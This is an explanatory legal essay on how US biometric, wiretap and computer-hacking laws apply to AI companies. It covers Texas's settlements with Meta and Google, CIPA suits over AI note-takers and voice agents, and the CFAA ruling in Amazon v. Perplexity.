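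In 2001, Texas law let a company sell or share a person's faceprint if the person agreed. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the collection and use of biometric identifiers*, a 2009 amendment, narrowed that exception to consent for identifying someone who has disappeared or died. The other exceptions cover requested financial transactions, disclosures that another statute requires or permits, and police warrants. A company in Texas therefore usually cannot license a user's faceprint, even with the user's consent.

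The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, whether careless or deliberate. The act does not define a violation, so it is unclear whether ten scans of one face count as one violation or ten, a question that caused much trouble in Illinois.

The act's text was mostly clear as applied to a photo service that scans faces to name people, but companies had reason to doubt that any attorney general would sue. As late as February 2022, Clifford Chance's *Texas AG Sues Meta (FKA Facebook) Over Biometric Data Collection and Use* (2022), a law firm's note for businesses, said that the lack of a private right of action mitigated the litigation risk. David Oberly, a lawyer who advises companies on biometrics, told Biometric Update that the act had "largely flown under the radar" until the Meta settlement.

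### The case against Meta

In 2011, Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, the feature at issue, which measured the faces in uploaded photos and suggested names for the people shown. According to the Texas Attorney General, the company turned it on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade ran face recognition on virtually every face in the photos they uploaded.

Paxton sued on February 14, 2022, a year after a court approved Facebook's $650 million settlement in Illinois and a few months after Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut the feature down. According to a note by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*, the state accused Meta of taking face data without consent and using it to train DeepFace, its face-recognition program. The state also sued under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, its consumer-protection statute,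 which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

The complaint alleged "tens of millions of violations" of CUBI (Miller, 2022, *Facebook sued in Texas by AG Paxton for alleged biometric privacy violations*). Even 20 million violations at $25,000 each would come to $500 billion. A judge could have chosen almost any sum below that, so Meta could tell almost nothing from the statute about what it would owe if it lost.

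The case settled before a verdict. The state wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, under oath, and the trial court refused to block the deposition. Meta took the dispute to the Texas Supreme Court. Before the justices ruled, according to The Texas Lawbook, the two sides went to mediation on May 30, 2024 and announced an agreement in principle the next day. They filed the final terms on July 30, and Meta admitted no violation.

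Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in five installments: $500 million within 30 days, then $225 million a year until 2028 (Swift 2024, *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*). At a discount rate of 10 percent, those payments were worth about $1.2 billion when Meta signed. The total is more than double what Facebook paid in Illinois, but Texas has more than twice as many people. The settlements come to roughly $47 per resident in Texas and $52 in Illinois, despite the much higher penalty in the Texas act. The Illinois money went to a class of users and their lawyers, but the Texas money goes to the state's general fund and its lawyers, so the Texans whose faces Meta scanned get nothing directly.

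The court's judgment orders Meta not to use biometric data in ways that violate CUBI or the consumer-protection statute, which Meta already had a duty to obey. More unusually, it lets Meta describe a planned or current use of biometric data to the attorney general, who has 30 days to respond. If the state approves or stays silent, it cannot later sue Meta over that use under its biometric laws, unless circumstances change materially or Meta's description was false or misleading. If the state objects, the parties have 60 days to try to resolve the matter, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The Tribune describes the notice as mandatory, but it appears optional in the wording Swift quotes, which covers conduct about which Meta "seeks to confer with the State".

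The procedure also protects models. Once a project has cleared it, Texas cannot argue that Meta's continued use of the resulting model is unlawful because of how Meta processed pictures or recordings during training. The state's original suit had asked the court to make Meta destroy models and algorithms trained on Texans' biometric data, which could cost an AI company more than a fine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that the settlement does not require this destruction and appears designed to prevent it in future.

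The procedure gives Meta a reason to bring a risky project to the state before launch and removes legal uncertainty that can make firms too cautious or too careless. But it applies to only one company, and a missed deadline counts as approval. It also requires an office that can judge, within 30 days, how a model uses faces and voices.

### Private lawyers working for the state

Two private firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, served as co-counsel to the attorney general. According to Reuters' *Legal Fee Tracker*, their contracts entitled each firm to the smaller of 11 percent of the recovery and four times its hourly charges. The top rate was $945 an hour, or $3,780 after the multiplier. The multiplier compensates a firm for the risk of losing the case and receiving no fee.

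The 11 percent option would have given each firm $154 million, so the hourly option applied. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that Keller Postman charged about $93 million in fees for about 28,000 hours, roughly $3,300 an hour, and McKool Smith charged about $43 million. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, gives a higher figure of $143 million for the state's total payment to the two firms, presumably because it includes expenses. That is about 10 percent of the settlement, well below the 20 to 40 percent that lawyers typically take in Illinois.

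The contracts drew criticism mainly for how Paxton awarded them. Texas law lets the attorney general hire outside firms without seeking bids, and legislators have no way to challenge the choice. Keller Postman's lead lawyer on the case, Zina Bash, was a senior counsel to Paxton until early 2021. By ProPublica's count, Paxton's office had signed 13 contingent-fee contracts, which pay a firm only if it wins, since 2015. The attorneys general of California and New York had signed none in that time. Florida requires bids for most such contracts and caps the fee at $50 million.

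Paxton told state senators that companies of this size have "practically unlimited resources that would swamp most legal teams". Chris Toth, a former director of the national association of attorneys general, found this hard to accept because Paxton's office had more than 700 lawyers. The two firms did help Texas win $1.4 billion, of which the state kept about nine-tenths.

The way Paxton paid for the suits may help explain their timing. Through 2019, he had hired outside firms only for free or by the hour. He signed the first contingent-fee contracts in 2020, and both biometric suits followed in 2022. Under such a contract, the state risks little by suing even the richest defendant, and the firm has a strong reason to look for a statute with a high penalty. The text of the act had hardly changed since 2009, but suing under it had become much cheaper for the state. Private suits in Illinois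 also helped by showing that Facebook would pay.

Contingent fees may also affect what a settlement contains. Darren McCarty, a former head of civil litigation in Paxton's office and later a whistleblower against Paxton in another matter, told ProPublica that because private lawyers' pay depends on the money recovered, they have an incentive to focus on it and neglect terms that would protect residents. The Meta biometric settlement fits that description to some extent, though there was less conduct left to change because Meta had already removed the feature. Texas does obtain product changes in other cases. In a child-safety settlement in August 2026, Meta agreed to stricter age checks, a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and no notifications during school hours by default (Texas Tribune, 2026).

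### The case against Google

Paxton sued Google under CUBI in October 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Google can depose Texas in biometric data privacy lawsuit*, the suit concerned Google Photos, the voice-operated Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a home display. The state alleged that Google was storing records of faces and voices. Faegre Drinker's *Texas Attorney General's Office Zeroes In on Data Privacy* (2024), a law firm's note, calls the suit a "copycat" because an Illinois judge had approved Google's $100 million settlement of a similar case that month. The firm advises any company that settles an Illinois biometric case to expect to hear from Texas if its conduct reached that state.

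Google was already defending a separate suit that Paxton had filed in January 2022 over location tracking. In January 2025, a Texas appeals court held that Google lacked sufficient ties to the state for Texas courts to hear the location case. Days later, another appeals court ruled that Google could question the state under oath about its allegations in both cases.

Despite these wins, Google announced on May 9, 2025 that it would pay $1.375 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025), the sum covers both suits and a third claim, that Google recorded some searches in its private browsing mode. The total therefore does not show how much the biometric claim was worth. Texas had not joined the $391.5 million settlement over location tracking that Google reached with 40 states in 2022.

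Google changed very little in return. It had to update the wording of its privacy disclosures, which it said it had already done or announced. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, said the claims were old and concerned policies that Google had "long since changed", and told ProPublica that the agreement would put no new restrictions on its practices. The 40-state settlement was much smaller but restricted Google more, limiting how it could share location data with advertisers and requiring yearly compliance reports.

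The agreement also removed a precedent. The Supreme Court of Texas vacated the appeals court's judgment in the location case, without considering the merits, so that the trial court could carry out the settlement, according to its *Orders Pronounced October 24, 2025* (2025). Other out-of-state companies that Texas sues cannot rely on that ruling as Google did. Google signed the final agreement a week after that order. The state's outside firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, billed $156.5 million, about half of it for the biometric case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026).

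Both suits concerned an older kind of AI, software that recognizes faces and voices. Texas's threats over newer products have so far been general. Paxton's office called the Meta settlement a warning to any company that violates Texans' privacy, and in 2024 it set up a privacy unit to enforce CUBI and other laws. Other statutes may be easier to use against a platform or chatbot that does not scan anyone. For example, Texas is suing the chat platform Discord for up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer-protection statute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*.

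### The 2025 exemption for AI training

In 2025 the legislature made many of those threats moot by passing the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the state's general AI law, which amended CUBI effective January 1, 2026. CUBI no longer applies to the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A second exemption covers AI developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate security incidents, fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity.

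Security companies had wanted the second exemption because the suits against Meta and Google had made their much smaller customers worry about what the act allowed. According to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity on Use of Biometric* (2025), one county had asked the attorney general whether a school district's vendor could legally provide certain security features. The county may have been too cautious, or the features may have been just what the act was meant to control.

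A plain reading of the new text gives these results:

| What a company does without asking | Does CUBI forbid it now? |
|---|---|
| Trains an image generator on photos of faces | Probably not, since the system identifies nobody |
| Edits a user's selfie without matching the face to anyone | Probably not |
| Suggests names for people in a user's photos, as Facebook did | Yes, because the system identifies specific people |
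| Matches shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves | Probably not, because of the security exemption |
| Lets private buyers find a stranger's name from a photo | Yes, unless the purpose is security |

The security exemption has no exception for systems that identify people, so a face-search company like Clearview could argue that the exemption covers its service. The first exemption draws a line similar to the Ninth Circuit's in *Zellmer*, where a measurement counted only if it could identify someone. But the Texas exemption depends on what people use the system for, not what the data could reveal. A voiceprint that could identify its owner is exempt as long as the system does something else with it.

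The exemption does not specify whose use of a model counts. If a developer releases a general vision model and a customer adapts it to name people in street video, the state might argue that the developer has lost the exemption too. The developer would then have reason to forbid such uses and check for them. If only the developer's own use counts, it could leave identification to its customers and keep the exemption. The exemption also covers training, processing and storage but does not mention sale, so a company that licenses recordings of people to AI developers cannot be sure it is protected.

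Under another new clause, CUBI's rules on possession and destruction, and its penalties, apply if a company captures identifiers to train AI and later uses them for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions. Old training data can therefore become a source of liability.

Under the amendment, the fact that a photo is online does not by itself show that the person in it has agreed to a face scan, unless that person made it public. The law firm Alston & Bird infers that companies still need notice and consent for identifiers in pictures that someone else posted. A scraper can rarely tell who posted a picture or who approved it, so this clause should make it hard to build a commercial face-search engine from web photos. The clause matters much less to developers of image generators, because the training exemption means they do not need consent.

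The exemption is mixed evidence for the deterrence hypothesis. Companies clearly took the act seriously once the state had sued Meta and Google. But a developer that had spent money on getting Texans' consent before training a model gained little from it after 2025, when competitors that had waited could legally train without that expense. Illinois's cap reduced the cost of a violation, but Texas went further and removed the duty for most model training. Developers who expect legislatures to respond this way have less reason to comply early.

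### One enforcer or many

EFF used the Meta settlement to argue for private suits, noting that it was the first public enforcement of a law that had existed for decades. EFF argued that state regulators do not always have the resources or the will to enforce privacy laws, and that companies will not make compliance a priority without strong enforcement. Mario Trujillo, the EFF lawyer who wrote the argument, added that Texans could have had justice sooner with a right to sue, according to Route Fifty's *Texas' $1.4B settlement with Meta highlights the need for data privacy protections*.

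The dates support EFF's position. Texas's act went more than twenty years without a suit, while Illinois's went seven. Facebook ran Tag Suggestions in both states, but Illinois users had sued and won court approval of a settlement before Texas sued. A private right of action does not guarantee quick enforcement, however, as Colorado's cell phone law shows.

The case for a single enforcer rests largely on Illinois, where most of the defendants were employers with fingerprint time clocks. CUBI covers those clocks too, but Paxton's two suits were against companies that had allegedly scanned millions of people. This is close to Robert Jackson's view that prosecutors should choose the cases with the greatest public harm. An attorney general can also overlook a missing form that hurt nobody, and can tell a company in advance that a project is acceptable, which a private plaintiff's lawyer cannot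 promise on behalf of all the others.

Voters can remove an attorney general who abuses this power, but they cannot remove a plaintiffs' lawyer. Elections are a weak check on inaction, though, because voters seldom hear about suits that nobody filed. Paxton has cited the two settlements in his campaign for the U.S. Senate, but for two decades there was no sign that any attorney general lost votes for ignoring CUBI.

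## Wiretap and other old privacy laws applied to AI tools

California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), lets far more people enforce it than Texas's biometric act does. Anyone whose conversation a company intercepts without consent can sue for $5,000 per violation without showing a loss. The legislature passed CIPA in 1967 with telephones in mind, but plaintiffs now use it against websites and against AI tools that answer phones, analyze customer-service calls and take notes in meetings. In the AI cases, judges have to decide whether the software company acts for one of the speakers or counts as an eavesdropper. Many base that decision on whether the company could use the conversations for its own purposes, such as training its models.

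### How plaintiffs' firms pick a law

According to Clark Hill, plaintiffs' firms look for old statutes, such as Colorado's cell phone directory law, that let people recover fixed sums or legal fees and have produced few court decisions. They then file a wave of suits to find out how broadly courts will read the wording. The lack of case law helps them because defendants have no earlier ruling that would end the case quickly.

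California's 2015 law on automated license-plate readers, cameras that turn pictures of plates into searchable records, fits the pattern. Operators must publish a policy on matters such as who may use the data and how long they keep it. Damages start at $2,500 per violation. Few people sued until a driver named Bartholomew sued the operator of a San Francisco parking garage for having no public policy. The trial judge dismissed the case because Bartholomew had not alleged any harm, but an appeals court revived it, holding that running the cameras without the required policy was harm enough. Plaintiffs have since sued shopping malls, hotels, hospitals, grocery stores and companies that sell the readers. Clark Hill reports a "growing number" of these class actions but gives no count.

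Plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits under the Colorado law in at least eight states, and the defendants now include credit-reporting agencies. A federal judge in California ruled in January 2026 that plaintiffs may at least seek the law's penalties for a whole class. Defendants argue that the law violates the First Amendment, and Colorado and several other states have filed a brief defending it. Colorado's legislature ended its 2026 session without amending the law.

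CIPA has produced many more lawsuits. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business coalition that sponsored a bill to narrow the act, counted about 600 suits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). That count excludes demand letters and probably thousands of arbitrations, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *California Legislature Passes SB 690*.

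Most of these lawsuits rest on a provision that the California legislature added in 2015, which forbids anyone to use a pen register without a court order. A pen register is a device that records the numbers a telephone dials but not what the callers say. Plaintiffs argue that a website uses one when its advertising software passes a visitor's internet address to another company, and most federal trial judges in California have let such claims proceed. The provision has an exception for consent, but read literally, that exception covers only providers of communication services, so other businesses with websites may have no sure way to comply.

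The coalition's examples include a solo lawyer in Los Angeles who went after about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of a single client, also a lawyer. Neither had ever been a customer of the companies. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a family-owned solar installer facing a claim for more than $35,000 over its website.

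### Who counts as an eavesdropper

Suits over AI tools mostly rely on older parts of the act that protect the contents of a conversation. Section 631 forbids tapping a telephone line, learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation, and using anything learned that way. It also covers anyone who helps, so a restaurant can be liable along with its software supplier. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

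People are not liable under section 631 for wiretapping their own conversations. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California appeals court rejected a claim against a man who taped his own phone call and played it to others. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the state's supreme court allowed a claim against someone who listened in on a call between a divorced couple at the ex-wife's request. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and added that the auditor could be a mechanical device.

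An AI vendor's software is like the tape recorder if it serves only the business that bought it, and like the secret listener if the vendor also wants the conversation for itself. Federal judges in California have developed two tests to tell these apart.

Under the extension test, a vendor is an extension of its client unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), FullStory supplied software that replayed visitors' keystrokes and clicks on Noom's website. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the data itself, so the judge treated it as an extension of Noom, like a tape recorder.

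Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) defended this test by arguing that Section 631 already has a separate clause against using what a wiretapper learns, and that this clause would add nothing if the ban on listening also required use. The judge also noted that the *Ribas* court had not asked why the second listener was on the line. The tests give different results for a vendor that has kept the right to use conversations but has not exercised it.

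*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google's call-center software, which uses AI to listen to customer-service calls, including calls to Verizon. The judge dismissed the case in June 2024 but let an amended complaint proceed on February 10, 2025. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its AI model on the calls. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected both arguments. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026), contract terms reserving Google's right to use the data were enough to make it plausible that Google could do so.

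Six months later, another judge of the same court applied the test to a call to a restaurant. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and credit card number to an automated voice run by ConverseNow. The company's website told potential clients that its "self-learning system" improved with the millions of conversations it handled each month, and its privacy policy mentioned improving its products and advertisements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that these statements made ConverseNow a third party. If each call counts as a violation, 100,000 calls would cost a vendor $500 million.

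ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call because its assistant had answered the phone. The judge disagreed because callers thought they were speaking to Domino's. On that reasoning, a vendor might become a party by taking a few seconds to name itself at the start of the call.

A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss still needs evidence. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse, whose website used another firm's chat software. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* explains that the plaintiff had shown only that the chat firm could read her messages, not that it had read them or tried to. This defense is weaker for an AI vendor, because software that transcribes and summarizes a call has to process what the speakers say.

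### The federal wiretap law and the video law

The federal wiretap law, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, is less strict for vendors because it usually requires only one person in the conversation to consent. It also exempts a communications provider that intercepts messages "in the ordinary course of its business".

An Illinois federal judge relied on that exemption to dismiss the claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* in January 2026. RingCentral, a phone-service provider, used AI to transcribe calls to dental clinics, summarize them and gauge the callers' mood. The plaintiff sued only under federal law. The judge accepted that secret listening is a real injury and did not rule out another attempt. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the judge considered AI analysis essential to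 the service because RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform". According to ZwillGen, the ruling also distinguished training one's own model from selling targeted advertising. Training on calls therefore helped make ConverseNow an eavesdropper under California law but did not remove RingCentral's federal exemption. A weakness of the Illinois reasoning is that a phone company could widen its own exemption by advertising more AI features as part of its product.

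One-party consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or wrong. Plaintiffs use this exception to bring California's stricter rule into federal law, arguing that the recording breaks CIPA and that the customer's consent is therefore invalid. A court could answer that the supposed crime is not separate, because it is the recording itself.

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids video rental stores to disclose what their customers watch. Plaintiffs now use it to seek damages of $2,500 per violation from websites that report visitors' viewing to advertisers. In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide, in *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, who counts as a "consumer" under the act. Michael Salazar alleges that a Paramount sports site disclosed to Meta which videos he had watched. He subscribed to the site's newsletter, but a federal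 appeals court held that the act protects only subscribers to audiovisual material, according to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*. Faegre Drinker, in *From Blockbuster to Browser*, expected the justices to hear the case in the term that began in October 2026. A ruling for Salazar would make almost any site with videos and a mailing list a possible defendant.

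### Note-takers and voice agents

The most advanced case over an AI note-taker is against Otter.ai, whose software can join a video meeting and transcribe it. The plaintiffs say Otter recorded people without their consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter answered that it acts as the meeting host's tool, like a tape recorder. *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), from Baird Holm, reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California let the main state and federal wiretap claims proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. A claim under Illinois's biometric law also survived. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Mealey's, reports that the judge dismissed a claim of unauthorized computer access and found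 that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. No court has yet decided whether Otter broke the law.

Granola, sued in July 2026, captures sound from the user's own computer, so no extra participant appears on the screen. The plaintiff says the company advertises this as an advantage. Granola posts a notice in the meeting's chat only if its customer turns the feature on. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that on certain plans Granola allegedly uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other people in the meeting have no account, so they cannot opt out.

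Bleicher and Landis also describe a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent took a caller's order at a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard a notice that the call "will be recorded" but says it did not indicate that an AI company would keep the conversation to improve its own models. The suit is in state court and makes no federal claims, probably because state courts can be less strict about proof of injury. Google benefited from the stricter federal rule in July 2026, when a judge dismissed a suit over its Gemini assistant. The plaintiffs objected that Google had let Gemini analyze their email, chats and video calls by default, but they could not name any personal information it had accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

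Hospitals and doctors are now defendants too. In two California suits, patients say AI tools recorded their medical visits without consent and the resulting notes falsely stated that the patients had agreed.

### California narrows the law, but not for AI tools

Senate Bill 690, which California's governor signed on September 30, 2026, ends most private suits over pen registers. The original version would also have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the wiretap and recording rules. That version passed the state Senate 35 to 0 in 2025, then stalled in the Assembly, where privacy groups argued that it would legalize secret surveillance. Ortiz reports that Meta, Amazon and Google backed the bill, whose supporters publicly emphasized small businesses such as the solar installer.

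In its analysis, the Assembly committee accepted the complaint about pen registers but not the broad exemption, noting that the older sections protect the contents of conversations and that courts had long applied them online. The final bill therefore bars private suits only over pen registers on websites and apps. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers suits that began up to two years earlier, so it probably ends thousands of pending cases. As in Illinois and Texas, legislators reduced a liability that companies had already incurred.

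Passing a visitor's internet address to an advertiser without a court order may still be illegal, but only California's attorney general can now enforce the rule against a website. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that the attorney general has not focused on such cases but that a successor might. California has in effect made the provision dormant again by leaving it to a single enforcer, the same arrangement under which Texas's biometric law went unused for two decades.

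The bill does not help Otter, Google or ConverseNow, whose cases concern the contents of conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to look at CIPA's other "decades-old statutes that are also susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". Plaintiffs' firms are moving to section 631, the federal wiretap law and fraud claims, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026). Some sue over cookie banners that fail to honor a refusal, so a business that added a banner to avoid CIPA suits can be sued if the banner is faulty.

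### Ordinary technology or risky practice?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in its *SB 690 Support Letter* that plaintiffs have "contorted" CIPA to bring frivolous suits. This is largely right for pen-register claims. Even the committee that saved the rest of the act called most of these violations ordinary and benign. Lawyers apparently chose the Sacramento plumbers by location and trade, and the plumbers' websites did what countless others do. A slightly more careful plumber would have been just as likely to receive a demand letter, so in Calfee and Craswell's terms, a fixed sum of $5,000 gave plumbers almost no added reason to take care.

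Outcomes in the suits over AI tools correspond more closely to the defendant's conduct. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the plaintiff accused Salesforce of intercepting chats between customers and companies that used its software. The judge at first found too little in the complaint to suggest that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its client. The claim survived in 2024 because the plaintiff had added detailed allegations that Salesforce used chats to train AI models and improve its products. A vendor can therefore lower its risk by giving up the right to use its clients' conversations, though it then loses a convenient source of training data.

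CIPA protects the speaker's choice of who may listen. People who know that a stranger is on the line can hang up, or leave out a credit card number or a diagnosis, but people who find out afterwards cannot. That is a response to the critics' better argument, that nobody is hurt when a model is trained on a pizza order. The committee also observed that harm often comes long after the violation, which is true of copied faceprints too. Its analysis describes a suit over Meta's tracking software on hospital websites, in which the plaintiffs' expert searched one site for ulcerative colitis and saw an advertisement about the disease on Facebook within two hours.

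Liability under CIPA still corresponds poorly to risk. The $5,000 is the same for a pizza order as for a medical visit, and under the capability test a vendor whose contract allows training on calls can count as an eavesdropper even if it never trains on them. Farley and Saladrigas report that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' websites for statements about training and use published client lists to find more defendants. The ConverseNow and SoundHound complaints both quote the companies' own privacy policies. A vendor that describes its training openly is therefore easier to sue than one that doesn't, unless it also tells the people on the call.

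## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, data scraping and AI agents

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, in 1986. Prosecutors and companies have used it ever since, but its application to AI developers is new. Plaintiffs have sued under it over the collection of training data and the use of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, lawyers also began to argue over whether a developer violates the act when its model enters a computer without being told to. By then, courts had narrowed the act considerably, mostly in cases unrelated to AI.

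### Access "without authorization"

The act's central offense is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Congress did not define "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The definition does not specify who decides what a person is entitled to.

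The act is mainly a criminal law. A first offense of obtaining information carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. Separate provisions punish damage to computers, with up to ten years for a first offense if the damage was deliberate.

Since 1994, section 1030(g) has also let anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. A plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, mostly from investigating and repairing an intrusion. The deadline for suing is two years. The act provides neither statutory damages nor legal fees for winning plaintiffs, which makes it unattractive to the firms that file class actions in Illinois and California. A million people whose posts a company copied could recover nothing unless the copying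 had caused them this kind of loss.

### How the courts narrowed it

For years, prosecutors and companies argued that a website's terms of service set the limits of authorization, so breaking them was a form of hacking. During this period, federal prosecutors brought the best-known case over bulk copying. In 2011 they charged the programmer Aaron Swartz under the act and other laws for downloading millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Swartz faced a possible sentence of decades in prison and died by suicide in 2013, before the trial.

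The Supreme Court rejected much of the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had run a license plate through a police database for money in an FBI sting. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The government argued that a person is "not entitled so to obtain" information when the purpose is forbidden. The Court held, six to three, that "so" refers only to obtaining information by using the computer. A person therefore exceeds authorized access by entering files or databases that are off limits, not by misusing information that is available to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and observed that the government's reading would criminalize reading the news on a work computer.

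A footnote left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can be a limit written into a contract or policy. This matters a good deal to AI companies because most websites that object to scraping, the automated copying of web pages, do so in their terms of service.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the gate metaphor to scraping. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop and tried to block its access. The court reasoned that a page anyone can read without a password has no gate, so copying it is probably not access "without authorization", even after the owner objects. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, which lasts only until trial, and federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit are free to disagree with it.

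hiQ won on the hacking law and still lost the dispute. Later in 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it.

### What this means for training data

Where a site does have a gate, the owner has more power. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. A company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter violates the act. Together the three rulings suggest the following results for a developer collecting text in the western states:

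| How the developer gets the text | Does it violate the act? |
|---|---|
| Copies public pages that need no login | Probably not, under *hiQ* |
| Keeps copying public pages after the owner objects | Probably not, since LinkedIn had objected too |
| Logs in with its own account and copies more than the terms allow | Unsettled, because of the *Van Buren* footnote |
| Keeps logging in after the site has revoked its access | Probably, under *Power Ventures* |
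| Logs in with a stolen password | Yes |

Developers get much of their training text from public pages, so the act threatens only part of their data collection, as website owners have noticed. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts, it claimed breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, but not a CFAA violation.

Some plaintiffs still bring claims under the act. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Denial v. OpenAI complaint* (2025) lists claims ranging from copyright infringement to larceny in a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft. Only the "Unregistered Class" brings the hacking claims. Its members are apparently authors who never registered their copyrights and therefore usually cannot sue for infringement, so the CFAA is a fallback for them. An earlier suit, which Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes, accused OpenAI of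 exceeding its authorized access by collecting users' data through ChatGPT and through sites that had built ChatGPT in. Neither theory fits the act well after *Van Buren*, because copying a public post does not bypass any access restriction, and a user who types into ChatGPT is sending data to OpenAI.

### Agents that act for a user: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. A user can ask the assistant to find and buy a product on Amazon, which it does through the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent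 ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

On March 9, 2026, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Customers had allowed Perplexity's assistant into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had not, and the judge held that only Amazon's permission counted. The holding followed fairly directly from *Power Ventures*, though the lawyer Kieran McCarthy called the decision "shockingly poor". On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) identifies this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents under the act.

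The appeals court addressed the prior question of who "accesses" Amazon when the assistant shops there. It held that on these facts the user does, with Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably does not violate either law. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction.

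The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and it sent the dispute back to the trial court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still try to prove different facts there or rely on other claims, such as breach of contract.

EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as technically sound because users, not Perplexity, operate the browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* records that the institute and the ACLU had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading. If Amazon had won, a website could have made a browser's maker liable for hacking by sending it a letter. A concern about the ruling is that shops now have less control over software that acts in their customers' accounts and can make mistakes with their money. Amazon can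 still block the software by technical means if it can recognize it.
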